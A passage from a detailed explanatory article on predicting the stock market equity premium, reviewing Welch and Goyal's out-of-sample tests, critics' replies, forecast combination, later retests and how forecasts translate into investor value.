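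The investment-capital ratio had slightly smaller errors than the historical mean, and its R² is negative because of the adjustment. The book-to-market ratio was about as accurate as the historical mean. "Failed" is therefore too strong for these two predictors over the full test, although neither improved on the historical mean by a useful amount.

The regression on all the variables shows how misleading in-sample fit can be. It had the best in-sample score of the five, 13.81%, and the worst out-of-sample score, −139.03%. Its first forecasts relied on about a dozen slopes estimated from only 20 annual observations. Its typical error was about 22 percentage points, compared with 16 for the historical mean. Those errors imply an out-of-sample R² of roughly −90% even without the adjustment for the number of coefficients, which is severe with so many.

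### The consumption-wealth ratio built two ways

Martin Lettau and Sydney Ludvigson proposed the consumption-wealth ratio in 2001. If people expect high returns on their savings, they can afford to spend more today, so high consumption relative to wealth and income should come before high returns. The predictor is

cay(t) = c(t) − β₁ × a(t) − β₂ × y(t)

where c, a and y are the logarithms of consumption, wealth and income. The two β coefficients come from the preliminary regression mentioned earlier, which Lettau and Ludvigson estimated on the full sample.

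Welch and Goyal tested this version and one that re-estimates the β coefficients at each date from the data then available. In both cases, they updated the slope that links the predictor to returns only as new data arrived. The annual data run from 1945 to 2005:

| β coefficients estimated from | Out-of-sample R² | Last 30 years | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sample | 16.78% | 7.60% | +1.61 |
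| Data then available | −4.33% | −12.39% | −0.14 |

With full-sample coefficients, the ratio is by far the best annual predictor in the study. With coefficients that a forecaster could have known, it does worse than the historical mean. (The article calls this version the worst single-variable model, but stock variance, net share issuance and the long-term bond yield and return all have lower scores in its own tables.)

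Lettau and Ludvigson assumed that households know how consumption, wealth and income move together in the long run, even if economists need decades of data to estimate the relation. If they are right, the full-sample ratio could reveal what households expect, even though investors could not have calculated it at the time. A few decades of data may be too little to estimate the relation well, so the second version's failure does not disprove the relation.

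However, *tay's as good as cay* (Brennan and Xia, 2005) attributes the ratio's predictive power mainly to look-ahead bias. Brennan and Xia replaced consumption with calendar time, which contains no information about households' plans, and the new variable predicted returns equally well. The full-sample regression may simply find a trend in wealth that later data helped to determine. Wealth far above that trend is likely to fall back, but a forecaster at the time could not have known where the trend would be. This makes it hard to treat the 16.78% as evidence about households' expectations.

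### The oil shock and the thirty years after it

Welch and Goyal found that many models appeared successful because of the 1973–1975 recession, which followed a sharp rise in oil prices and covers only three observations in annual data. The S&P 500 fell 41%, from 108.29 in October 1973 to 63.54 in September 1974, and recovered to 95.19 by June 1975.

As with October 1987, one extreme return can dominate the comparison. If the premium is −35% in a year for which the historical mean forecast 5% and a model forecast 0%, the model's squared error is 375 squared percentage points lower than the historical mean's. By a rough calculation from its reported scores, equity issuing's total reduction in squared error over its 59 annual forecasts was only about 560.

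The oil shock accounted for about half of the investment-capital ratio's gains and more than half of the dividend-price ratio's out-of-sample gains in its best period, 1937 to 1984. It also made equity issuing's score significant. It was not important for the dividend yield, which had forecast well in several other episodes but had large errors between them.

Welch and Goyal note that these years are consecutive and belong to one unusual episode, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate successes. But they add that investors would want a model to predict a crash, and that nobody could have known in advance which years to leave out. They doubt that economists would have dismissed the episode as unusual if it had counted against the predictors.

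The following 30 years, from 1976 to 2005, give clearer evidence. These scores measure how well the existing models fitted those years, without new regressions for the shorter period:

| Model | In-sample R², last 30 years | Out-of-sample R², last 30 years | Out-of-sample R², all forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | −4.80% | −15.14% | −2.06% |
| Dividend yield | −5.52% | −20.79% | −1.93% |
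| Earnings-price ratio | −2.08% | −5.98% | −1.78% |
| Book-to-market ratio | −12.37% | −29.31% | −1.72% |
| Investment-capital ratio | −8.09% | −18.02% | −1.77% |
| Net share issuance | −5.14% | −8.63% | −5.07% |
| Equity issuing | −10.36% | −15.33% | 2.04% |
| Best combination so far | – | −43.40% | −22.50% |

The only annual model that did well over these years was the consumption-wealth ratio with full-sample coefficients, which scored 7.60% but used information that was not available at the time. The adjustment lowers each single predictor's out-of-sample score for these years by roughly 4 percentage points if it counts only 30 forecasts, but all of those scores would still be negative without it.

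The in-sample results are more damaging. Those regressions used slopes estimated from data that included the full 30 years, yet even without the adjustment, all of them except perhaps the earnings-price ratio's fitted those years worse than a constant. Estimation error should also be largest early in a test, when there is little data, but these models tended to forecast well early and badly late. Welch and Goyal take this as a sign that the relations are unstable. Their critics put more weight on the low power of out-of-sample tests.

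The comparison is less decisive because the 30-year period begins just after the models' best years and because the models' failures were not independent. Many models forecast low premiums during the strong markets of the 1980s and 1990s, so they were wrong about the same events. Most of the poor performance of the dividend and earnings ratios came from the late 1990s, but most of the other predictors had been doing poorly for longer.

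### Monthly forecasts

The monthly tests cover 18 predictors, most with data from December 1927 to December 2004. One addition is the cross-sectional premium, which compares the valuations of stocks that respond strongly to the market with those of stocks that respond weakly. Another is Campbell and Thompson's model with consumption, wealth and income as separate variables.

In-sample, eight of the 18 were significant at the 10% level for logarithmic returns and 11 for simple returns. The difference may arise largely because some variables predict volatility rather than the premium itself. If logarithmic returns follow a bell curve, the average simple return rises with volatility even when the average logarithmic return does not change, so a predictor of volatility can appear to predict simple returns. Welch and Goyal credit this point to Geert Bekaert.

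Only the term spread (0.22%), equity issuing (0.14%) and inflation (0.01%) had a positive out-of-sample R² for simple returns without further restrictions. Of these three, only equity issuing was significant in-sample. The book-to-market ratio had one of the higher in-sample scores, 0.81%, but the lowest out-of-sample score, −3.28%.

More predictors had positive scores after Campbell and Thompson's restrictions, which include replacing negative forecasts with zero. The table lists the models that Welch and Goyal considered most promising, apart from net share issuance:

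| Model | In-sample R² | Unrestricted out-of-sample R² | Restricted out-of-sample R² | Restricted, last 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity issuing | 0.80% | 0.14% | 0.30% | −1.00% |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.20% | −0.08% | 0.25% | −1.06% |
| Term spread | 0.18% | 0.22% | 0.21% | −0.81% |
| Dividend-price ratio | 0.33% | −0.30% | 0.17% | −1.09% |
| Cross-sectional premium | 0.99% | −0.94% | 0.15% | −0.41% |
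| Consumption, wealth and income | 1.87% | −2.05% | −0.34% | −1.60% |

A monthly R² of 0.2% or 0.3% can be worth having, but none of these models kept a positive score over the last 30 years. The term spread gained more during the oil shock than over the whole test, so it had a net loss in the remaining years. All of the cross-sectional premium's net gain came in the short period after August 2001, although its forecasts began in 1957.

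Another problem with the consumption, wealth and income model is that the government publishes the data one to two months late. With restrictions, the model's root mean squared error was 0.0088 percentage points a month below the historical mean's if the data were available immediately, but 0.0162 points above it with a one-month delay.

### Five-year forecasts

Slow-moving predictors might do better over longer periods, and two models did. The investment-capital ratio had an in-sample R² of 33.99% and an out-of-sample R² of 12.99%, or 28.00% over the last 30 years alone. The consumption-wealth ratio had an out-of-sample R² of 9.10%, even when its coefficients were estimated only from data available at the time.

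The investment-capital ratio's success came largely from the market's fall after 2000. The table shows its forecasts of the total logarithmic premium over the next five years:

| Forecast made in | Actual premium | Historical mean | Investment-capital ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 58% | 30% | 22% |
| 1996 | 27% | 31% | 9% |
| 1997 | −23% | 31% | −1% |
| 1998 | −19% | 33% | −9% |
| 1999 | −25% | 34% | −7% |
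| 2000 | −8% | 34% | −6% |

The ratio predicted a negative premium from 1997 onwards, while the historical mean still predicted more than 30%. By a rough calculation from the reported scores, the four forecasts from 1997 to 2000 reduced squared error by about as much as the ratio did over the whole test. These four forecasts overlap and all cover the same market decline, so they amount to little more than one successful prediction. Welch and Goyal call the model promising but hesitate to endorse it, because the evidence comes from so few separate five-year periods.

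Longer horizons generally did not improve the forecasts. The dividend-price ratio scored −1.19%, or −26.09% when forecasts began in 1965. The regression on all the variables fell to −499.83%, and the method that picks the combination of variables with the best record so far scored −14,465.67%.

### Attempts to improve the regressions

Welch and Goyal also tried several ways to improve the predictors. One was to average dividends or earnings over up to ten years, which smooths out temporary swings. No version that was significant in-sample produced good forecasts over the last three decades. The ratio of ten-year earnings to price had an annual out-of-sample R² of 2.12% in the test from 1902, but −11.45% in the test from 1965.

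Welch and Goyal also applied two published corrections for the bias that least squares produces in small samples when a predictor moves slowly. One of them made more predictors significant in-sample, but neither improved the forecasts overall.

A third approach was to combine each model's forecast with the historical mean. With the best weight chosen in hindsight, the combination can't do worse than the mean. For annual equity issuing, that weight was 0.67 on the model, and it reduced the typical error by 0.39 points. When the researchers instead learned the weight from past forecasts, the combination's typical error was 0.06 points higher than the mean's. The same happened with nearly all the predictors. Smaller departures from the mean would have helped, but forecasters could not have learned the right size from the data in time.

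### How far the results reach

Welch and Goyal made their conclusions more cautious before publication. In the abstract of their 2004 working paper, they wrote that the equity premium had not been predictable "for all practical purposes", and that none of the variables would have helped a real investor beat the historical mean. In the published article, they recommended "a healthy skepticism" and concluded that economists had yet to find a variable with meaningful and robust forecasting power.

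The published wording fits the evidence better. The tests show that most of these regressions forecast poorly and unreliably, especially after 1975, but they do not prove that returns are unpredictable. Real predictors can forecast worse than the historical mean because of estimation error, and other variables or nonlinear models might do better. However, the tests favored the predictors in one respect, because they included the data that earlier researchers had used to discover them.

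The results are also weak evidence about published finance research as a whole. In *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research*, Chen and Zimmermann (2022) examined predictors of which stocks will outperform others. They found that nearly all of those results could be reproduced, and that 74% of the average return remained in the first three years after the original samples ended. Results for the equity premium replicated poorly, but they had only two broad studies to draw on, both involving Goyal and Welch.

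The scores evaluate only forecasts of the mean return. *Persistence-Robust Break Detection in Predictive CoVaR Regressions* (2024) points out that a variable that cannot predict the mean might still predict other parts of the distribution, such as the size of a bad loss. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) notes that the main statistics in the 2008 article are based on squared error, and tests the same predictors with other scores that are consistent for the mean.

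Welch and Goyal report no hit rates, but their monthly tables show how often each forecast was negative. The term spread predicted a fall in only 3.7% of months, so its hit rate must have been close to that of the always-up rule. The dividend yield predicted a fall in 54.2% of months. If the market rose in 60% of all months, random forecasts with that share of falls would have an expected hit rate of only 49%. The dividend-price ratio predicted a negative premium from January 1992 onwards, so it must have been wrong about direction in many months of the 1990s boom, as well as about the size of returns.

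## Replies to Welch and Goyal and later retests

Campbell and Thompson's reply appeared in the same issue of the *Review of Financial Studies* as Welch and Goyal's paper, after the two teams had exchanged drafts that reached opposite conclusions. Campbell and Thompson agreed that plain regressions forecast poorly. But they argued that no sensible investor would have accepted every forecast from those regressions, and that adding a little theory was enough to make many of them beat the historical mean.

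### Ruling out implausible forecasts

A regression estimated on a few decades of noisy returns can produce a slope that nobody would believe. In the early 1930s, the earnings-price ratio was very high, which should have pointed to high returns. The estimated slope was negative, however, so the regression forecast a negative premium and made large errors. Campbell and Thompson therefore impose two restrictions:

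- If the slope has the wrong sign, the forecaster sets it to zero and uses the historical mean.
- If the forecast premium is negative, the forecaster replaces it with zero.

The second restriction lowers expected squared error if investors never hold shares when they expect to earn less than on Treasury bills. The conditional mean is then never negative, so zero is always closer to it than a negative forecast is. If the conditional mean is 0.3% and the regression forecasts −0.5%, the forecast's expected squared error exceeds the unavoidable minimum by 0.64, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of zero.

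These are some of Campbell and Thompson's monthly out-of-sample R² values, for tests ending in 2005:

| Predictor | No restrictions | Slope only | Forecast only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | −0.65% | 0.05% | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| Smoothed earnings-price ratio | 0.33% | 0.42% | 0.38% | 0.43% |
| Book-to-market ratio | −0.43% | −0.43% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.52% | 0.51% | 0.57% | 0.55% |
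| Long-term bond yield | −0.19% | −0.19% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Equity issuing | 0.34% | 0.34% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Consumption, wealth and income | −1.36% | −1.36% | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Default spread | −0.19% | −0.19% | −0.19% | −0.19% |

The smoothed ratio divides average earnings over ten years by the current price, both adjusted for inflation. With both restrictions, eight of the 12 predictors beat the historical mean, up from five without them.

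Campbell and Thompson still rely on some hindsight, because they refer to the sign estimated over the full sample, which a forecaster in 1950 did not have. In theory, a high dividend-price ratio should clearly go with high returns, but Welch and Goyal doubt that anyone could say which sign to expect for other variables.

The restriction on forecasts, which replaces every negative forecast with zero, also affects the two scores differently. It can lower squared error, but the restricted model never predicts a fall, so its hit rate cannot reflect any information about direction that the negative forecasts contained.

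### Coefficients fixed by valuation theory

For valuation ratios, Campbell and Thompson go further and take the whole forecast from theory. They start from the Gordon growth formula, with D/P for the dividend-price ratio:

R = D/P + G

Companies grow by reinvesting the earnings they do not pay out. If they pay out a share D/E of earnings and earn a return on equity (ROE) on what they keep, growth is

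G = (1 − D/E) × ROE

Substituting this into the first formula gives a forecast from the dividend-price ratio. Because D/P equals D/E times E/P, the same forecast can be written in terms of the earnings-price ratio:

R = (D/E) × (E/P) + (1 − D/E) × ROE

Suppose companies pay out half their earnings, the earnings-price ratio is 5% and the real return on equity is 6%. The forecast real stock return is 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 6% = 5.5%. Subtracting a real interest rate of 1.5% gives an equity premium of 4%.

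The forecaster uses today's valuation ratio, the average payout ratio to date and the average ROE over the past ten years. The forecaster fixes the constant at zero and the slope at one, so the forecast does not depend on the past relationship between the ratio and subsequent returns.

Campbell and Thompson tried 11 versions. Without restrictions, their monthly out-of-sample R² ranged from −0.66% to 0.32%. With fixed coefficients it ranged from 0.24% to 0.97%, and every version improved. A selection:

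| Forecast based on | No restrictions | Fixed coefficients | Fixed, 1980–2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend-price ratio | −0.66% | 0.42% | −0.54% |
| Earnings-price ratio | 0.12% | 0.76% | 0.07% |
| Smoothed earnings-price ratio | 0.32% | 0.97% | 0.01% |
| Smoothed earnings-price ratio, plus growth | 0.11% | 0.72% | 0.16% |
| The same, minus real interest rate | 0.15% | 0.52% | 0.02% |
| Book-to-market ratio, plus growth | −0.35% | 0.33% | 0.00% |

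Campbell and Thompson attribute the improvement to the familiar statistical principle that a false restriction can still improve forecasts if it removes more noise than it adds bias. This explains only part of the improvement. For the smoothed earnings-price ratio, by the formula given earlier, estimating a constant and a slope should reduce R² by about 0.2 percentage points over this test, but the score rose by 0.65 points.

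Another part may come from the average level of the forecasts. Welch and Goyal's averages imply a premium of about 3.1% a year before 1927 and 6.0% afterwards. The historical mean was therefore too low for much of the test, so any forecast with a higher average had an advantage, whether or not it moved with returns. The table fits this explanation. In theory, a forecast of the *excess* return should subtract the real interest rate, but doing so lowered the scores of all four growth-adjusted measures. The plain smoothed earnings yield, which makes neither adjustment, had the highest score, 0.97%.

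The results also weaken over time. From 1980 to 2005, the 11 fixed-coefficient forecasts had monthly scores between −0.54% and 0.16%, and seven were slightly positive. Campbell and Thompson attribute the dividend-price ratio's poor result to the growing importance of share repurchases, which pay shareholders but do not count as dividends. They also point out that a forecast can continue to predict returns while its advantage over the historical mean shrinks.

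### How often the restrictions bind

Welch and Goyal agreed that a forecaster could reasonably rule out negative forecasts. But they found that this restriction applied to many models' forecasts most of the time or nearly so, replacing 54% of the monthly forecasts from the dividend yield, 52% of those from ten-year earnings, and 45% of those from the cross-sectional premium. The restriction on slopes hardly mattered in their tests, which begin after the 1930s.

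Where both teams tested the same predictor with both restrictions, their scores can be compared directly once the degrees-of-freedom adjustment is removed. It lowers Welch and Goyal's monthly figures by about 0.15 points:

| Predictor | Forecasts set to zero | Campbell and Thompson | Welch and Goyal | Welch and Goyal, unadjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 23% | 0.55% | 0.25% | 0.40% |
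| Equity issuing | 7% | 0.50% | 0.30% | 0.45% |
| Term spread | 4% | 0.46% | 0.21% | 0.36% |
| Dividend-price ratio | 32% | 0.08% | 0.17% | 0.32% |
| Earnings-price ratio | 18% | 0.18% | −1.03% | −0.88% |
| Book-to-market ratio | 44% | 0.00% | −2.23% | −2.08% |

The two teams report nearly the same numbers for the first three predictors. Their results for the earnings-price ratio differ widely, probably because Campbell and Thompson estimate its slope on returns back to 1872, while Welch and Goyal use none from before 1927. Different start dates cannot explain the gap for the book-to-market ratio, whose data start in the 1920s in both studies.

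Welch and Goyal then looked for models that were significant in-sample and also had a significant positive score after the restrictions. Eleven models were significant in-sample, but seven of those had negative scores. The remaining four were the cross-sectional premium, equity issuing, the dividend-price ratio and the Treasury bill rate. The term spread narrowly missed significance in-sample and might count as a fifth.

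Even these successes looked fragile. The cross-sectional premium beats the historical mean only if its negative forecasts between July 1957 and January 1963 are replaced. In the monthly results, all five had negative scores over the last 30 years. The two teams mostly had the same evidence but disagreed about whether to keep believing in a relation that had faded since 1975.

### What a failed test can show

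Atsushi Inoue and Lutz Kilian (2004) and John Cochrane, in *The Dog That Did Not Bark* (2008), raised the more basic objection that out-of-sample tests are more likely than in-sample tests to miss a real relation. An in-sample test uses every observation both to estimate the slope and to test it. An out-of-sample test leaves the early years out of the evaluation and relies on forecasts made with badly estimated slopes. In their article, Welch and Goyal acknowledge Inoue and Kilian's finding that the out-of-sample tests used there have less power than in-sample tests and about the same rate of false positives.

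The loss of power is large enough to matter. Suppose a predictor has a true monthly R² of 0.5% that never changes, and the first forecast uses 240 months of data. Over the next 30 years, its expected total gain in squared error, measured in units of the monthly return variance, is

360 × 0.005 − ln(600/240) = 0.88

The first term is the predictor's contribution and the second is the accuracy lost by estimating its slope. The total varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.1. The predictor therefore has roughly a 40% chance of doing worse than the historical mean over the three decades, and about a 30% chance over 60 years.

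Cochrane also cites evidence from dividend growth, which such tests leave out. The dividend-price ratio has to forecast something, and it has done little to forecast dividend growth, so it is harder to believe that it doesn't forecast returns. This supports long-run predictability, but it does not give a forecaster a reliable slope for predicting next year's return.

Welch and Goyal reply that their critics calculated the wrong kind of power, because the calculation assumes that the model is correct and stable, which is what is in doubt. They see an out-of-sample test, like a test for correlated errors, as a check on a regression that has already passed in-sample. They argue that nobody would propose a predictor that had failed in-sample, so the relevant question is how often a stable predictor that has passed in-sample also passes out-of-sample.

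They estimated this by simulation. They fixed each slope at its full-sample value, generated artificial histories in which it never changed, and counted how often the forecasts were significantly better than the mean:

| Annual predictor | Passes, all simulations | Passes, if significant in-sample |
|---|---|---|
| Book-to-market ratio | 42% | 67% |
| Investment-capital ratio | 47% | 77% |
| Net share issuance | 57% | 78% |
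| Equity issuing | 72% | 85% |

Only equity issuing passed in the actual data. If the four results were independent, there would be about a 4% chance that at most one of four stable predictors would pass. The true chance is higher because all four forecast the same market, but together the failures are much stronger evidence than any single failure.

Conditioning on in-sample success is the right approach for this purpose, but the percentages are probably too high. The simulations assume that the true slope equals the estimated one. Researchers tend to notice predictors whose estimated slopes happen to be large, so the true slopes are likely smaller. Halving a slope cuts the true R² to about a quarter and makes the test much more likely to miss the relation. Even if the 67% figure is correct, a stable book-to-market relation would fail the test one time in three.

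One of the simulation results also looks wrong. Welch and Goyal report that the book-to-market ratio beat the mean in 78% of simulations, and that no simulation was as bad as the ratio's actual result, a loss of 0.01 percentage points. For both to be true, the other 22% of simulations would all have to fall between zero and that tiny loss.

Welch and Goyal's other argument is that the models failed late in the tests, whereas estimation error would suggest early failures. They add that a test giving less weight to early forecasts would have more power and would make the models look even worse.

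This argument is strong against estimation error in general, but weaker for the valuation ratios, because their extreme values in the 1990s magnified any error in the slope. It also doesn't rule out bad luck, which is as likely late in a test as early. Slopes estimated from the full sample also fitted the last 30 years badly, which is stronger evidence of instability.

Welch and Goyal also applied a formal stability test, the CUSUMQ, which tracks the running total of squared errors. With data from 1927, it rejected stability for every monthly model and nearly every annual one. They call it a weak test, and its rejections are hard to interpret here because changes in volatility can also cause them. Returns were far more volatile in the 1930s than in later decades.

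The low power therefore matters most when testing whether a predictor has any relation to returns. The out-of-sample R² already shows whether a published regression would have given better forecasts, and power matters there only for guessing whether the result will continue.

### Why averaging forecasts helps

Another reply was to stop looking for one good predictor. A forecaster can run a separate regression on each predictor and average the forecasts. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works*, use a formula that shows why this lowers squared error. For weights w that add up to one,

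MSFE of the combination = Σ wᵢ × MSFEᵢ − Σ wᵢwⱼ × Dᵢⱼ

The first sum is the weighted average of the individual MSFEs. The second runs over all pairs of forecasts, and Dᵢⱼ is the average squared difference between forecasts i and j.

Suppose the return is 1% and two forecasts are 3% and −2%. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. Combining the forecasts with equal weights gives 0.5%, which misses by half a point, so its squared error is 0.25. This equals the average squared error minus a quarter of the squared difference between the two forecasts, or 6.5 − 25/4.

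The MSFE of an equally weighted forecast combination is never higher than the average MSFE of its members, although it can be higher than that of the best member.

Averaging also reduces the cost of estimating slopes. Suppose 15 unrelated predictors each have a true monthly R² of 0.1%, and the forecaster has 240 months of data. The approximate expected scores against the historical mean are:

| Method | Expected R² |
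|---|---|
| One predictor | −0.32% |
| One regression on all 15 | −4.75% |
| Average of 15 separate forecasts | +0.17% |

The large regression uses all the available information, but its forecast includes the noise in 15 estimated slopes. The average gives each slope a weight of only one-fifteenth, so most of the noise cancels out. If the predictors all carried the same information, no noise would cancel, and the average would also score −0.32%.

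Such an average stays close to the historical mean. Smaller departures from that mean would have helped Welch and Goyal's models too, but here the forecaster doesn't have to learn the right size from past errors. At the market's usual monthly Sharpe ratio, the average in this example would almost never be negative, so it would have the same hit rate as the always-up rule, with a lower squared error than the historical mean.

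David Rapach, Jack Strauss and Guofu Zhou argued for this method in *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction* (2010). They averaged quarterly forecasts from 15 of the variables that Welch and Goyal had studied. From 1965 to 2005, the simple average had an out-of-sample R² of about 3.6%. The individual predictors were as unreliable as Welch and Goyal had found, but they tended to fail at different times.

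### Forecasting the parts of the return

The sum-of-the-parts method avoids estimating slopes altogether. Miguel Ferreira and Pedro Santa-Clara, who proposed it in *Forecasting Stock Market Returns* (2011), split the market's logarithmic return into three parts:

return = growth in the price-earnings ratio + growth in earnings + log(1 + dividend-price ratio)

In the simplest version, the forecaster assumes that the price-earnings ratio will not change and adds the latest dividend-price ratio to the average earnings growth of the past 20 years. If earnings have grown by 5% a year and the dividend-price ratio is 2%, the forecast return is about 7%. If bills yield 3%, the forecast premium is about 4%.

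The historical mean includes past returns that came from investors paying more for the same earnings. If the price-earnings ratio rises from 15 to 20 over 20 years, the increase adds ln(20/15)/20, or 1.4 percentage points, to the average annual return. The historical mean carries those points forward, as if the ratio would keep rising, while the sum-of-the-parts forecast leaves them out.

Ferreira and Santa-Clara reported an out-of-sample R² of more than 1.3% for monthly returns and 13.4% for annual returns. Like Campbell and Thompson's fixed coefficients, their method adds a growth rate to the current dividend-price ratio. In Dichtl and colleagues' tests, the few strategies that still produced significant gains for investors were based on it.

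### Newer predictors tested on later data

Researchers kept proposing new predictors after 2008. Using data to the end of 2021, Goyal and colleagues tested 29 of them, from 26 papers, along with 17 of the older variables. The samples include the years in which the original authors found their results, which favours the predictors. Even so, more than a third of the newer variables were no longer significant in-sample. Half of those that remained significant forecast poorly out-of-sample. A small number did reasonably well both in-sample and out-of-sample.

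This verdict is milder than the one in an earlier working paper, which also used data to 2021. In that paper's abstract, Goyal and colleagues reported that a majority of variables had lost their in-sample support and said that much of the literature appeared obsolete.

Results for individual variables are available from a still earlier draft, with data to 2020. Welch, Goyal and Zafirov, in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, advise readers to ignore any variable that is not significant in-sample, and then to look for a significant positive out-of-sample R² and a similar slope in both halves of the data. Five predictors were significant on both tests, at the 10% level or better, in at least one version:

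| Predictor | Horizon | In-sample t-statistic | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accruals (earnings not yet received in cash) | Year, version 1 | 2.98 | 16.68% |
| | Year, version 2 | 2.73 | 12.49% |
| Year-end consumption growth | Year, version 1 | −1.77 | 6.85% |
| | Year, version 2 | −3.40 | 4.86% |
| Companies' cash flow | Year, version 1 | −1.42 | −7.34% |
| | Year, version 2 | −3.08 | 5.16% |
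| Investment-capital ratio | Quarter | −3.42 | 2.26% |
| Treasury bill rate | Month | −1.71 | 0.14% |

The investment-capital ratio and the bill rate are older predictors, so only three of the 29 newer ones are on the list. Cash flow did well in one annual version and badly in the other. The bill rate only just passed, and one more year of data could change its result.

A Bonferroni correction for 46 variables raises the 5% threshold for a t-statistic from 1.96 to about 3.27. Among these five, only the investment-capital ratio and one version of consumption growth exceed it. Two other variables in the draft had t-statistics that were larger in absolute value, 3.44 and −3.57, but their out-of-sample scores were −2.21% and −1.17%.

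The economic argument for consumption growth, given in *End-of-the-Year Economic Growth and Time-varying Expected Returns*, is that only fourth-quarter growth contains strong information about expected returns. The negative t-statistics mean that strong growth at the end of a year tended to come before low returns. An ordinary regression on all four quarters hides this relation, which would explain why earlier researchers missed it. However, choosing one quarter out of four also makes a chance finding more likely.

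Some variables passed only the out-of-sample test. Short interest, the volume of shares investors have borrowed and sold in the hope of a fall, scored 0.74% a month on that test but had an in-sample t-statistic of −1.28. Welch and colleagues' rule would discard it. That is reasonable for a variable picked from a long list, but the two results don't contradict each other, because a weak predictor can easily miss significance on either test.

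The draft also retested two predictors that Welch and Goyal had been reluctant to dismiss in 2008. Equity issuing, then the only annual predictor with a significant positive score, scored −15.68% and −0.32% in the two annual versions. The investment-capital ratio, which they had called promising for five-year forecasts, now passed at the quarterly horizon. The tests differ in dates and horizons, but the additional years clearly hurt equity issuing and helped the investment-capital ratio.

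### Conflicting results in recent retests

Feng and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion from the same family of data. They combine 13 predictors from Goyal, Welch and Zafirov's dataset to forecast the premium between 1996 and 2019. Weights chosen to minimise past squared error are unstable, so Feng and colleagues blend them with equal weights:

weight = λ × equal weight + (1 − λ) × optimised weight

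They use the formula above to choose the λ between 0 and 1 that minimises the combination's MSFE. At the one-month horizon, the combined forecasts had a positive out-of-sample R² however they split the sample, and the highest was 5.41%. For horizons of a year or more, methods that relied more on optimised weights did better.

Much of the conflict with Goyal and colleagues' disappointing results arises because they tested predictors one at a time, while Feng and colleagues combined them. Weak predictors can produce a useful combination even if each fails alone. But equal weights had a negative R² at one month, as did optimised weights, whereas Rapach, Strauss and Zhou had reported success with equal weights for 1965 to 2005. A blend of equal and optimised weights can beat both because its squared error is a U-shaped function of λ, and the lowest point can lie between the ends. However, Feng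 and colleagues found that λ was usually close to one at short horizons, so it is surprising that the blend did so much better than equal weights.

The 5.41% figure is also the best result from several sample splits, and the test period is short. If the test covered half of the 24 years, an R² of that size would have a standard error of nearly four percentage points. When Feng and colleagues extended the predictors to December 2024, their method still performed best at the one-month horizon, but the gains were smaller overall.

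Retests can also differ in what the model forecasts. Jacquier and colleagues used 39 monthly predictors from the same dataset, with returns from 1926 to 2024, but divided each return by the market's volatility over 12 months. An error of 8 points when volatility is 8% then counts the same as an error of 3 points when it is 3%. Without this scaling, the larger error would count about seven times as much under squared error. A predictor that scores well because of the 1930s or the oil shock would lose much of its advantage under the scaling, while one that works in calm markets would gain. Two researchers could therefore use the same predictors and months, both score by squared error, and still rank the predictors differently.

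## What a forecast is worth to an investor

Forecast errors cost an investor money only through the decisions they lead to. To value a forecast, a researcher has to choose a rule that turns it into a position, apply the rule over the test period and measure the result. The rule largely determines which statistical score the result will agree with.

### From forecast to position

Under the simplest rule, the investor puts everything in the market when the forecast excess return is positive and everything in Treasury bills when it is not, so only the sign of the forecast matters. Compared with staying in the market, the investor gains by avoiding falls and loses by missing rises. The hit rate measures how often the forecast has the right sign, but it does not measure how large the moves were.

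Under the second rule, the position grows with the forecast. A mean-variance investor, who likes a high average return and dislikes variance, chooses the share w of wealth in the market that maximises

w × f − (γ/2) × w² × σ²

where f is the forecast excess return, σ² is the variance of returns and γ is the investor's risk aversion. The best choice is w = f/(γσ²). With γ = 3 and a standard deviation of 4.5% a month, a forecast of 0.5% leads to 82% in the market. A forecast of 1% leads to 165%, partly with borrowed money, and a forecast of −0.2% to a bet of 33% against the market.

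For this investor, squared error is exactly the right score, provided that the variance is constant and known. Replacing the forecast return with the actual return r gives the payoff for the month, after the charge for risk:

w × r − (γ/2) × w² × σ² = [r² − (r − f)²] / (2γσ²)

The r² term is the same for every forecast, so the forecast with the lower MSFE always has the higher average payoff.

In the earlier four-month example, both the model and the historical mean forecast a positive return every month, so an investor who is either fully in or fully out of the market earns 2 points with either forecast. The mean-variance investor above earns 5.27 points with the model and 1.65 with the historical mean. After subtracting 0.17 points for the extra risk of the model's positions, the model's forecasts are worth 3.45 points more to this investor over the four months.

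### Direction weighted by size

Companies pay for professional interest-rate forecasts that often have errors as large as those of simple rules. To explain why, Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation: Profits versus the Conventional Error Measures*, calculated what a trader would have earned from forecasts of Treasury bill rates. Profits were closely related to directional accuracy but had little relation to conventional measures such as the root mean squared error.

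This result is expected under the all-in-or-out rule, because a trader who acts on direction gains nothing from a better estimate of size. It does not carry over directly to the equity premium, because the always-up rule dominates the comparison for stocks but not for interest rates, which have no built-in tendency to rise.

Granger and Pesaran, in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy*, argue for judging forecasts by the decisions they support. In the simplest case, the market can rise or fall and the investor can be in or out. If a rise earns G and a fall costs L, the investor should hold the market when the probability of a rise exceeds

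L / (G + L)

If the possible gain is 3% and the possible loss is 5%, investing is worthwhile only when the probability of a rise exceeds 62.5%. An investor who thinks a rise is 60% likely should stay out, even though predicting "up" gives the better expected hit rate. If entering the market costs half a percentage point, the gain shrinks to 2.5%, the loss grows to 5.5% and the threshold rises to 68.75%.

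In *On economic evaluation of directional forecasts* (2011), Blaskowitz and Herwartz favour a score of this kind, building on work by Granger, Pesaran and Skouras. In its basic form, the score is the size of the move, counted as positive if the forecast direction was correct and negative if it was wrong. The average score is therefore the trading profit that Anatolyev and Gerko use in their test.

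Blaskowitz and Herwartz point out that such a score is less sensitive to outlying forecasts than squared error. The drawback of this robustness is that the score, like the hit rate, does not distinguish cautious forecasters from reckless ones. The score suits an investor who always trades the same amount, but not one who bets more on larger forecasts.

### Comparing R² with the squared Sharpe ratio

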